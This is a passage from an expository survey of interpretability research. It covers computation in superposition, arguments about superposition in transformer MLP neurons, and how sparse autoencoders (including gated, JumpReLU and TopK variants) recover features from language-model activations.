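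Another neuron corrects this error by firing when a is positive and pushing the output for b below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. If b is active too, the model loses it, but this is rare when features are sparse.

In this model, each input and output feature still has its own axis. Neurons in a transformer read from a residual stream where features share dimensions, so their inputs would already contain interference.

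### Many ANDs from few neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied features that are either 0 or 1, with at most s of them active at once. One neuron can compute the logical AND of two such features:

ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing it for every pair among m features, with one neuron per pair, takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and have it fire when at least two of them are active. To find the AND of a particular pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

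A small version, with carefully chosen subsets instead of random ones, shows why this works. Eight features at the corners of a cube form 28 pairs, but 14 neurons are enough for all of them. Each neuron adds the values of the features at four corners, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Six neurons use the corners of the cube's faces, six use the rectangles formed by diagonally opposite edges, and two use the tetrahedra formed by alternate corners. Any two corners share exactly three neurons, and any three corners share exactly one.

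Suppose only features k and l are active. The three neurons that read both features each output 1, so their average is 1, the correct value for the AND of k and l. For k and an inactive feature j, one of the three neurons that read both also reads l and outputs 1, so the average is 1/3 when it should be 0. The average for every other pair is also at most 1/3, so a cut-off at 1/2 gives every AND correctly.

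The scheme fails as more features become active. With three active, true pairs have a value of 4/3 and false pairs have at most 2/3. With four active, a pair with only one active feature has a value of 1, the same as a true pair when only two features are active, so no fixed cut-off can separate true pairs from false ones.

In the random construction, the error shrinks as the layer gets wider. If each of d neurons reads any given feature with probability log²m/√d, a pair of features shares log⁴m neurons on average. Only a fraction log²m/√d of those neurons also read any given third feature, so its false contribution to their average shrinks as d grows. For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order log⁸m/ε² brings every reading within ε of its correct value.

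This result describes growth rates and may not be useful at realistic sizes. For m = 1,000, log⁸m is about 5 million, while the direct method needs 499,500 neurons. If the input features are in superposition, the required width rises to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the ANDs readable without any training. A linear probe may therefore find the AND of two concepts in a language model that never uses it.

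Stacking such layers is harder because errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after each computing layer to reduce interference before the next step. A network about m^(2/3)s² neurons wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then imitate a Boolean circuit with m features per layer. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in m. This works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate at most s features at every step.

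### How many neurons the computation needs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute m′ pairwise ANDs. If a single architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, each list needs different weights, and the weights must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits to distinguish the lists. A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). The bound holds even if only two input features are active at a time and the network makes some errors.

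Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, that is about ten million features, ignoring constants. This limit leaves plenty of room for superposition, but it is far below the exponential number of features a layer can store. Shi and colleagues make this comparison only for networks able to compute every task in a specified family, so a single task with a convenient structure may need fewer neurons.

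Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons when the inputs are not in superposition, but this does not contradict the bound. Their layer always computes the same complete set of ANDs, and the neuron count does not include the weights that would select particular ANDs and pass them on in compressed form.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network with about √m′ log m′ neurons, close to their limit. It computes the ANDs without error in a constant number of layers, provided the number of active features stays constant as the network grows. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network routes that input to overlapping groups of neurons reserved for those outputs. According to Adler and Shavit, later experiments found this technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

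In October 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues sketched a way to pack arbitrary small circuits, not just ANDs, into one network. They assumed that each circuit tolerates a little noise in its hidden activations and that each input needs only a few of the circuits. The number of circuits that fit then depends on how many parameters the large network has, not how many neurons. For example, suppose the network has a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and 4,000 neurons per layer, and each circuit needs 10 dimensions and 40 neurons per layer. Giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 100 circuits. Their method would allow about 10,000, because 1,000 × 4,000 is 10,000 times 10 × 40.

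In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) found that the sketch's error calculations were wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors blow up. They revised the framework, but the mistake shows how much these constructions depend on controlling noise from layer to layer.

### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Braun and colleagues seemed to have a trained example in 2025. Their network had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs, a task they called compressed computation. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

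Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to unintended mixing between inputs. Braun and colleagues had given each input a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional stream, and small overlaps between those directions let inputs leak into each other's outputs through the residual connection. This amounts to training a plain network on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the leaks. The network's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when the team removed M. The neurons had mostly specialised in the 50 strongest directions of M.

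One member of that team then helped find a version that does appear to work. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, with each input active 2% of the time. With squared errors, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. With the fourth power, the hundred small errors together add only 1% as much as the single large one, so training favours many slightly wrong outputs over a few useless ones.

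With the squared loss, the network learned half the functions perfectly and the rest not at all. With the fourth power of the error as the loss, it computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. The other exponents tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly across the functions.

The trained network assigns each input a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the input is positive. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights decode each codeword, roughly by inverting the input weights. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations caused by one input and placed them on the neurons of a second input's codeword. In every pair they tested, the largest output was the one for the second input.

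The choice of neurons for each codeword hardly matters. A hand-designed code with low overlaps and three fitted numbers came within 12% of the trained network's loss. The neurons in such a network are polysemantic, since each responds to about 11 inputs that need not be related.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can find computation in superposition, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention concurrent work by Alex Gibson on a related task that also produced binary codes. But the result depends on the loss. Elhage and colleagues obtained sharing with squared errors, perhaps because their model, unlike the compressed-computation network, ends in a ReLU that removes negative interference. Language models train on a different loss and have many layers through which errors can spread.

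### Linsefors's case against superposition in MLP neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, November 2026) argues that a typical transformer uses "superposition-type compression" in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

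She argues that if every part of the network used superposition, there would be too much interference. The constructions give this some support. Hänni and colleagues use half their layers for error correction. Adler and Shavit's network avoids errors altogether, but allowing v active features multiplies the resources it needs by about v·2^v·log m. At v = 50, 2^v alone is about 10¹⁵. Nobody has shown, though, that every design needs this much overhead. The trained network with the fourth-power loss keeps its errors small by outputting a value about a fifth too low for each active feature, but it has only one layer, so we can't tell from it whether the errors would stay small in a deep model.

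Linsefors also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. That comparison is surely right, since the neurons of all the layers together far outnumber the stream's dimensions, but a single layer may still have too few neurons for everything it could usefully compute. Adler and Shavit's counting argument also suggests a reason for features to share neurons. Specifying which two of a million features a neuron should combine takes about 40 bits, while a neuron attached to a 4,000-dimensional stream has 8,000 weights. If neurons did only such simple jobs, most of that capacity would be unused. A neuron that responds to hundreds of related inputs uses more of it and may still have a single interpretable meaning.

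Error correction could reduce the noise, but Linsefors thinks it is probably not worth it. There is some evidence that language models do it anyway. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) nudged residual-stream activations in various directions and found that small nudges had little effect. Larger nudges had more effect along a candidate feature direction, taken from pairs of contrasting prompts, than along a mixture of two such directions. A network that corrects small errors in each feature separately should behave this way, because a mixture splits the nudge into two smaller errors.

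The finding weakens her argument without refuting it. A network that only stores features in superposition also benefits from removing noise from them, and a monosemantic neuron with a negative bias already removes small amounts of it from the feature it reads.

Her remaining reason is that VPD, a method developed by the interpretability company Goodfire, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. VPD splits a model's weights into subcomponents that each do a small part of the computation, so one would expect more of them than neurons if many separate computations shared each neuron. This is her most direct evidence about a trained language model, but it depends on how well VPD can find shared computations where they exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test methods of this kind on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

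### More facts than neurons

Linsefors argues that language models don't need superposition to know more facts than they have neurons, as they appear to do. The objection that they know too many facts for this assumes that each fact needs its own neuron, or at least its own feature, and a simple example shows that it doesn't.

A layer could have one neuron for each of 200 countries and one for each of ten relations, such as "capital" or "currency". The France neuron raises the scores of all ten answers about France by 1, and the capital neuron raises the scores of all 200 capitals by 1. When both are active, Paris gets 2 and every other answer gets at most 1. The layer can thus answer 2,000 questions with 210 neurons, each with a single, readable meaning. If the stream has fewer than 2,000 dimensions, the directions for the answers have to overlap, as Linsefors's view predicts.

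This counts as superposition if every fact is a feature, since 2,000 facts share 210 neurons, but not if the features are countries and relations, since there is then one feature per neuron.

Models can also store facts in neurons that have no individual meaning. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for an MLP layer that stores F facts with on the order of F log F parameters, the most efficient rate possible. For a million facts and a 4,000-dimensional residual stream, this takes roughly a thousand neurons, ignoring constant factors. The neurons' input weights are random, so no single neuron represents a country, a relation or anything else. We therefore can't tell from the number of facts a model knows whether its neurons are interpretable.

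To settle that, researchers have to look at the neurons that trained models use for particular facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

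## How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Unlike researchers who build toy models, those who study a language model don't know the feature directions in advance. They must estimate both the directions and the features' strengths from the activation vectors, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Sparse coding

The problem is older than language models. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, traces it to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 explained the patterns of light that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to as a sparse code for natural images. A sparse code describes each item of data as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Given data vectors x_1, x_2 and so on, sparse coding looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are directions, and a list of coefficients α_i for each vector, that together minimise

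Σ_i ( |x_i − Dα_i|² + λ‖α_i‖₁ )

The first term is the error in rebuilding x_i from the dictionary. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The L1 penalty is a substitute, which standard optimisation methods can handle, for the more natural penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients. Finding the code with the fewest non-zero coefficients is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

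In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) describe the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first step holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code for each vector. The second holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary, keeping every column at length one.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind before choosing an SAE, which replaces the search with a single pass through a small network. They wanted a method that could handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE has much the same form as an MLP layer, so its ability to pick out features should be similar to the model's.

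### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, on the first line, gives one number for each latent. The decoder, on the second, rebuilds the vector as a sum of the columns of W_d, each scaled by its latent's value. Column i is therefore the direction that latent i stands for. The vector b_d moves the centre of the data to the origin before encoding and moves it back afterwards, while b_e sets a threshold for each latent. Training minimises

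L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

Since the ReLU makes every f_i zero or positive, their plain sum is the L1 penalty.

Training could shrink this penalty without making the code any sparser. Doubling a decoder column and halving its latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves what the latent adds to the penalty. Repeating this would make the penalty as small as one likes. To prevent this, researchers hold each decoder column at length one.

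The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain above zero. Suppose x is a feature of strength a along some latent's direction, and no other latent is active. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The latent's activation is therefore λ/2 too low, and it stays at zero if a is less than λ/2. This shrinkage is one reason researchers later developed other sparsity rules.

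One can tie the encoder to the decoder by making W_e the transpose of W_d, so that the same direction detects and represents a feature. Bricken and colleagues left the two separate. They found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which made the latents less likely to respond to each other's features.

### Training, and latents that never fire

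Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages and recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that each batch contained vectors from many passages. For every batch of 8,192 vectors, the SAE computes the codes, the reconstructions and the loss. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, discards the part that would only lengthen or shorten a decoder column, and adjusts the weights with Adam. They repeated this a million times, using each vector at most once, without labelling the text or specifying which features to find.

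During training, some latents stop firing on any input. The ReLU's slope is zero wherever its input is negative, so a latent that is off for every vector gets no gradient and tends to stay off. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, Bricken and colleagues revived latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the SAE's loss on about 819,000 vectors, drew one of these vectors for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of its loss, and pointed the latent's encoder and decoder along that vector. This gave the latent a chance to learn something the dictionary was missing. They also set its encoder weights to a fifth of the usual length so that it would fire only weakly at first and disturb the other latents less.

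The method increased the number of useful latents but caused sudden jumps in the loss, and some latents still died. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that the team studied most closely, 168 never fired across 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other odd properties. The team left both groups out of its analyses.

### Three directions in a plane

To see what the encoder can and cannot do, take three unit directions d_1, d_2 and d_3 in a plane, 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. Suppose the SAE has already learned these directions as its decoder columns. Its encoder is tied to the decoder and it has no biases, so latent i equals ReLU(d_i · x) for an input x.

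If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then x = d_1. The three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which are the correct feature strengths. The same holds for any single active feature at any strength.

Now let feature 2 be active as well, at half the strength, so that x = d_1 + 0.5d_2. The dot products are

d_1 · x = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

d_2 · x = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

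d_3 · x = −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75

The encoder returns (0.75, 0, 0), which understates the first feature and misses the second. The reconstruction 0.75d_1 leaves a quarter of the vector's squared length unexplained.

The vector contains enough information to do better. Because the three directions add up to zero, the codes that rebuild x exactly have the form (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t). No entry may be negative, so t must be at least zero, and the sparsest code is (1, 0.5, 0), where t = 0. This code also has the smallest L1 penalty of all the exact codes.

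Matching pursuit, a simple search method, can find the code (1, 0.5, 0). It takes the direction with the largest dot product with x, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the first round it assigns 0.75 to d_1, which is where the encoder stopped. The remainder has dot products of 0, 0.375 and −0.375 with the three directions, so the second round assigns 0.375 to d_2. After two more rounds the code is about (0.94, 0.47, 0), and further rounds bring it closer to (1, 0.5, 0).

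Separate encoder weights fix the error for some mixtures but introduce it in others. The latent for feature 1 reads every mixture of d_1 and d_2 correctly only if its encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with d_1 and 0 with d_2. Because the directions add up to zero, its dot product with d_3 is then −1. The latent correctly gives 1 for d_1 + 0.5d_2, but it gives 0.5 instead of 1 for d_1 + 0.5d_3.

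O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a search could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Amortising here means learning one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding and notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each vector.

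One remedy is to train an SAE as usual, then keep its decoder but use a search instead of the encoder on new vectors. Another is to give the encoder more layers. O'Neill and colleagues found that a deeper encoder could produce more interpretable latents than a standard one on GPT-2 activations.

The gap is a fault if the dictionary is meant to list what a vector contains, because a search gives a better list. It may not be a fault if the dictionary is meant to show which features the model can use. The model's own neurons can't run a search either, so a feature that only a search can find may be one that no single neuron can read. This supports the second reason Bricken and colleagues gave for choosing an SAE, though several neurons or layers working together can recover more than one encoder step can.

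### The MLP layer of a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training transformers that had no superposition. They made the activations sparser until only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they imagined a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts that case perfectly but has to split its prediction among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training a model to predict text may therefore favor polysemantic neurons even when nothing is in superposition.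 The team then left the transformer unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

"Towards Monosemanticity" studies a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons. The model was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and a second copy was trained from different random starting weights. The paper's dictionaries range from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, and most of the analysis concerns the dictionary with 4,096.

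In a one-layer model, multiplying a latent's decoder direction by W_out and the unembedding matrix shows, apart from a rescaling step, how much the latent raises or lowers each token's logit. SAE training uses only the activations, so these effects provide an independent check on what the latent seems to represent.

The team's most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. This script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Its share of those tokens rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5.

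The latent does not fire on all Arabic text. For example, it often does not fire on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fires instead. Over 40 million tokens, the first latent's activation correlated at 0.74 with a separate measure of whether the text was in Arabic script.

The latent's effects fit the same interpretation. The tokens whose logits it raised most were Arabic characters and the fragments of bytes that encode them. When the team set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced text that matched this interpretation.

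The Arabic-script latent would be hard to find by examining individual neurons. Its direction has sizeable components along 27 neurons, and the three largest components are negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Across all the neurons in the layer, the 20 strongest examples for each include only one passage in Arabic script in total. The second transformer, however, has a latent whose activation correlates with this one's at 0.91.

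Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They acknowledged picking these examples because simple rules can identify the relevant text, which is not true of most latents.

To judge more typical latents, Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic if one sees only the examples that activate them most, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. He gave up to 14 points based on how confident and specific an interpretation was and how well it fitted both the examples and the effect on the logits. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even form a hypothesis about it. The median for the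 latents' intervals was 12. With only one rater, who was on the team, the exact scores don't mean much, but bias in a blind test is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The team then automated the test using Anthropic's language model Claude, which wrote an explanation of each unit from examples and used it to predict the unit's activation on new text. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

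A control experiment shows that the first of these automated tests can mislead. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer, destroying what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". These are so easy to describe that the typical latent from the shuffled model scored higher on predicted activations than the typical latent from the real one. But predictions of the typical shuffled-model latent's effects on the output were no better than guessing. A good description of when a latent fires may therefore describe only the text, so the effects of the real model's latents are better evidence that they reflect the trained model.

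To measure how much of the MLP layer the dictionary captures, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise from setting the activations to zero. The reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's benefit with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because removing the layer entirely does so much damage that almost any substitute looks good by comparison. The team reports in an appendix that, in informal experiments, transformers trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similar percentages. The missing part of the benefit may also depend on a great many rare features.

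One latent fires on text in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on the underscore and makes capitals more likely. Together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Bricken and colleagues compare such groups of latents to finite state automata, machines that move between a few states by fixed rules. The latents in a group affect each other only through the text that the model writes, so the group is not a circuit in the usual sense.

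In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that the main results held for another one-layer model. He found that 92% of the latents were spread over more than ten neurons, and only 4% corresponded to a single neuron. However, more than half of his latents fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. His results also support the decision to keep the encoder and decoder separate, since the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical.

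### The residual streams of deeper models

At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the residual streams of two open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's, which did no harm on residual streams, and used far less data than Bricken and colleagues. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

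An automated test measured how interpretable each direction was. GPT-4 wrote a description of the direction from passages that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activation on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, the autoencoder's latents scored well above the residual stream's own axes, random directions and the directions of greatest variation found by principal component analysis. The stream's axes scored no better than random directions, as expected for a space without a privileged basis.

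The advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 of the smaller model, the latents were about as interpretable as the output of independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals. In the last layer, they were hardly better than the alternatives. Some of this may be due to the test, since later features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. The absolute scores were also modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, an arbitrary sample, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

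Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether the latents isolate what the model uses for a particular task. A model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". The team ran the larger model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents, and copied some of their values into the run on the original sentence. If c_j is a latent's value in the original run, c̄_j its value in the other and f_j its direction, the edit is

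x′ = x + Σ_j (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

where the sum covers the latents that the team chose to copy. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so sparsity seems to be what made the difference.

The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. This increase isn't directly comparable with the 79% for the one-layer transformer. An MLP layer only adds to the stream, and the rest of the model can bypass it, whereas a dictionary that replaces the stream has to carry everything the earlier layers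 computed at that position.

The method worked less well on MLP layers. In the middle and later ones, so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could end up with fewer live latents than neurons. Untying the encoder and decoder weights kept more latents alive. Bricken and colleagues had much less trouble, though with a much simpler model. They used separate encoder and decoder weights, far more data and resampling.

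Cunningham and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty to see whether one level of sparsity stood out as natural. The error rose smoothly as the codes became sparser. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

### When recovery is guaranteed

Interpretable latents could still point in different directions from the model's own features. To find out when an SAE recovers the model's features, theorists assume that the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and ask whether training would find those directions. This is harder than reading features along known directions because different dictionaries can explain the same data equally well, as Shi and colleagues point out.

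In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a tied SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty. They proved that the true directions minimise its loss, and that the latents recover the features exactly, if three conditions hold. The dictionary must have at least as many latents as there are features, no two feature directions may have a positive overlap, and the features must be so rare that two are almost never active together. The example in the plane shows why the last condition matters, since the encoder was exact when one feature was active but failed when two were.

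Cui and colleagues illustrate the failure with the same three directions. When the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns the code (0.3, 0, 0). No decoder could have recovered the original strengths, because strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) give the same activation vector, just as the dark red and the salmon pink did in the colour example. The encoder's only error is therefore returning (0.3, 0, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0).

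The condition on overlaps is restrictive, because at most 2m directions in an m-dimensional space can avoid positive overlaps with one another. The theorem therefore can't apply to a network that stores ten or a hundred times as many features as it has dimensions, which is the case dictionaries are meant to handle.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow many more features. They prove that the data determine the directions, up to small errors, under four conditions:

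- each activation vector contains only a few features, and this number does not grow with the size of the dictionary
- a feature that is present is strong enough on average to notice
- the feature directions are nearly orthogonal
- no feature appears in more than a small fraction of the vectors that contain any other given feature, where "small" means well below 1/√n for n features

Even then, the order and scale of the directions remain arbitrary, and a dictionary may split one feature into several latents.

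The last condition is probably the hardest to meet in language. With a million features, 1/√n is one in a thousand, so "Christmas" would have to appear in fewer than one in a thousand of the vectors that contain "December". In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√n, which in this case is 1/16.

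Chen and colleagues also prove that one training method finds the directions. The method sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a chosen fraction p of the inputs, instead of using an L1 penalty. After a fixed number of steps, with high probability, each feature has at least one latent that lines up with it, provided that the true directions are random, the features are about equally common, p is in a suitable range and the dictionary is large enough.

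If three equally strong features are active at a time and p is 1%, the proof requires roughly a million latents per feature. In simulations with these settings, fewer than three per feature were enough. The proof assumes that each latent learns alone, but in practice the SAE subtracts a feature from the error once some latent has learned it, which weakens the training signal for other latents to learn it again. The requirement that features be equally common reflects a real limitation, however. When half the features appeared less than 30% as often as the rest, the basic method recovered far fewer of them. Features in text differ in frequency by much more than that.

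Theorems of this kind explain why SAEs can work, but we don't know whether the activations of any language model meet their conditions. A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring sign. With a weak L1 penalty, about 15 latents were active at a time, and the SAE recovered 15% of the features. With a penalty 33 times as strong, about four were active and it recovered 77%. Dictionaries that kept only the k largest latents showed the same pattern. With k = 4, the SAE recovered all the features. With k = 13, it recovered only 11% of them, even though its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. Fewer than two features were active on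 a typical input, so the extra latents improved the reconstruction without corresponding to anything in the data.

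## Sparsity rules, dictionary size and reconstruction error

The SAEs of 2023 used an L1 penalty to keep most latents at zero, but the penalty also lowered the values of the active ones. In 2024 several groups developed sparsity rules without this side effect. That year Anthropic and OpenAI also trained dictionaries with millions of latents on commercial language models. Even dictionaries this large leave out much of what the activations contain.

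### How the L1 penalty understates activations

When a latent's correct value is a, the L1 penalty reduces it to a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a value of 1 becomes 0.5 and a value of 3 becomes 2.5. This shrinkage doesn't make the code sparser, since the latent is active either way.

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the SAE's loss for every active latent, whatever its value. L0 is the number of active latents. An active latent does best at its full strength, f = a, where it adds λ to the loss, while an inactive one adds a². The latent should therefore fire only when a is above √λ. This penalty is hard to train with because a latent's contribution to L0 jumps from 0 to 1 when it switches on and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

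*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by finding the number γ that gives the best fit when every reconstruction is divided by it. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1. SAEs with an L1 penalty had γ below 1, and γ fell further as the penalty grew.

The L1 penalty shrinks an SAE's feature strengths and evidently also leads it to learn worse directions, so correcting the strengths afterwards only partly fixes the problem. When the team froze an SAE's directions and relearned only the strengths, the shrinkage disappeared, but this closed only a small part of the gap between that SAE and the team's new design.

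### Gates and thresholds

The new design, the gated SAE, separates the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength:

f = 1[W_g(x − b_d) + b_g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m)

The first factor is a gate that equals 1 or 0 for each latent. The second gives the latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. To save parameters, each row of W_m is a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of W_g. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's input, so it no longer directly shrinks the strengths. But because the gate jumps from 0 to 1, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The team therefore added a second task, in which a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs x from the gate's inputs.

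On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs had γ close to 1 and typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. However, their loss is more complicated, so each training step runs the decoder twice and takes 50% more compute. To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents.

Because the two matrices share their directions, the gate amounts to a threshold on a single reading. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such a threshold directly. Their JumpReLU function leaves a reading z unchanged if it is above θ and otherwise replaces it with zero:

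JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 if not

Suppose a latent's reading is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. A ReLU needs a bias of −0.3 to reduce the false reading to 0, which also lowers the true reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of θ = 0.5 sets the false reading to 0 and leaves the true reading at 1.

JumpReLU SAEs penalize L0 directly. For any one input, a tiny change in the threshold θ almost never alters the loss, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly because a few readings always lie close to θ. Training estimates the slope of this average from readings within a narrow window around θ, a technique called a straight-through estimator. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs gave better reconstructions than gated SAEs at the same L0.

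The method adds two settings, the width of the window and the starting threshold. The penalty also controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a chosen L0 can take several training runs. JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. However, there are fewer than 80 of them in a dictionary of 131,000.

### Fixing the number of active latents

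Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided penalties altogether. Their team at OpenAI took up a rule from 2013 that keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The loss for a TopK SAE is just the reconstruction error |x − x̂|², and researchers set L0 by choosing k. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that best rebuilt x. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

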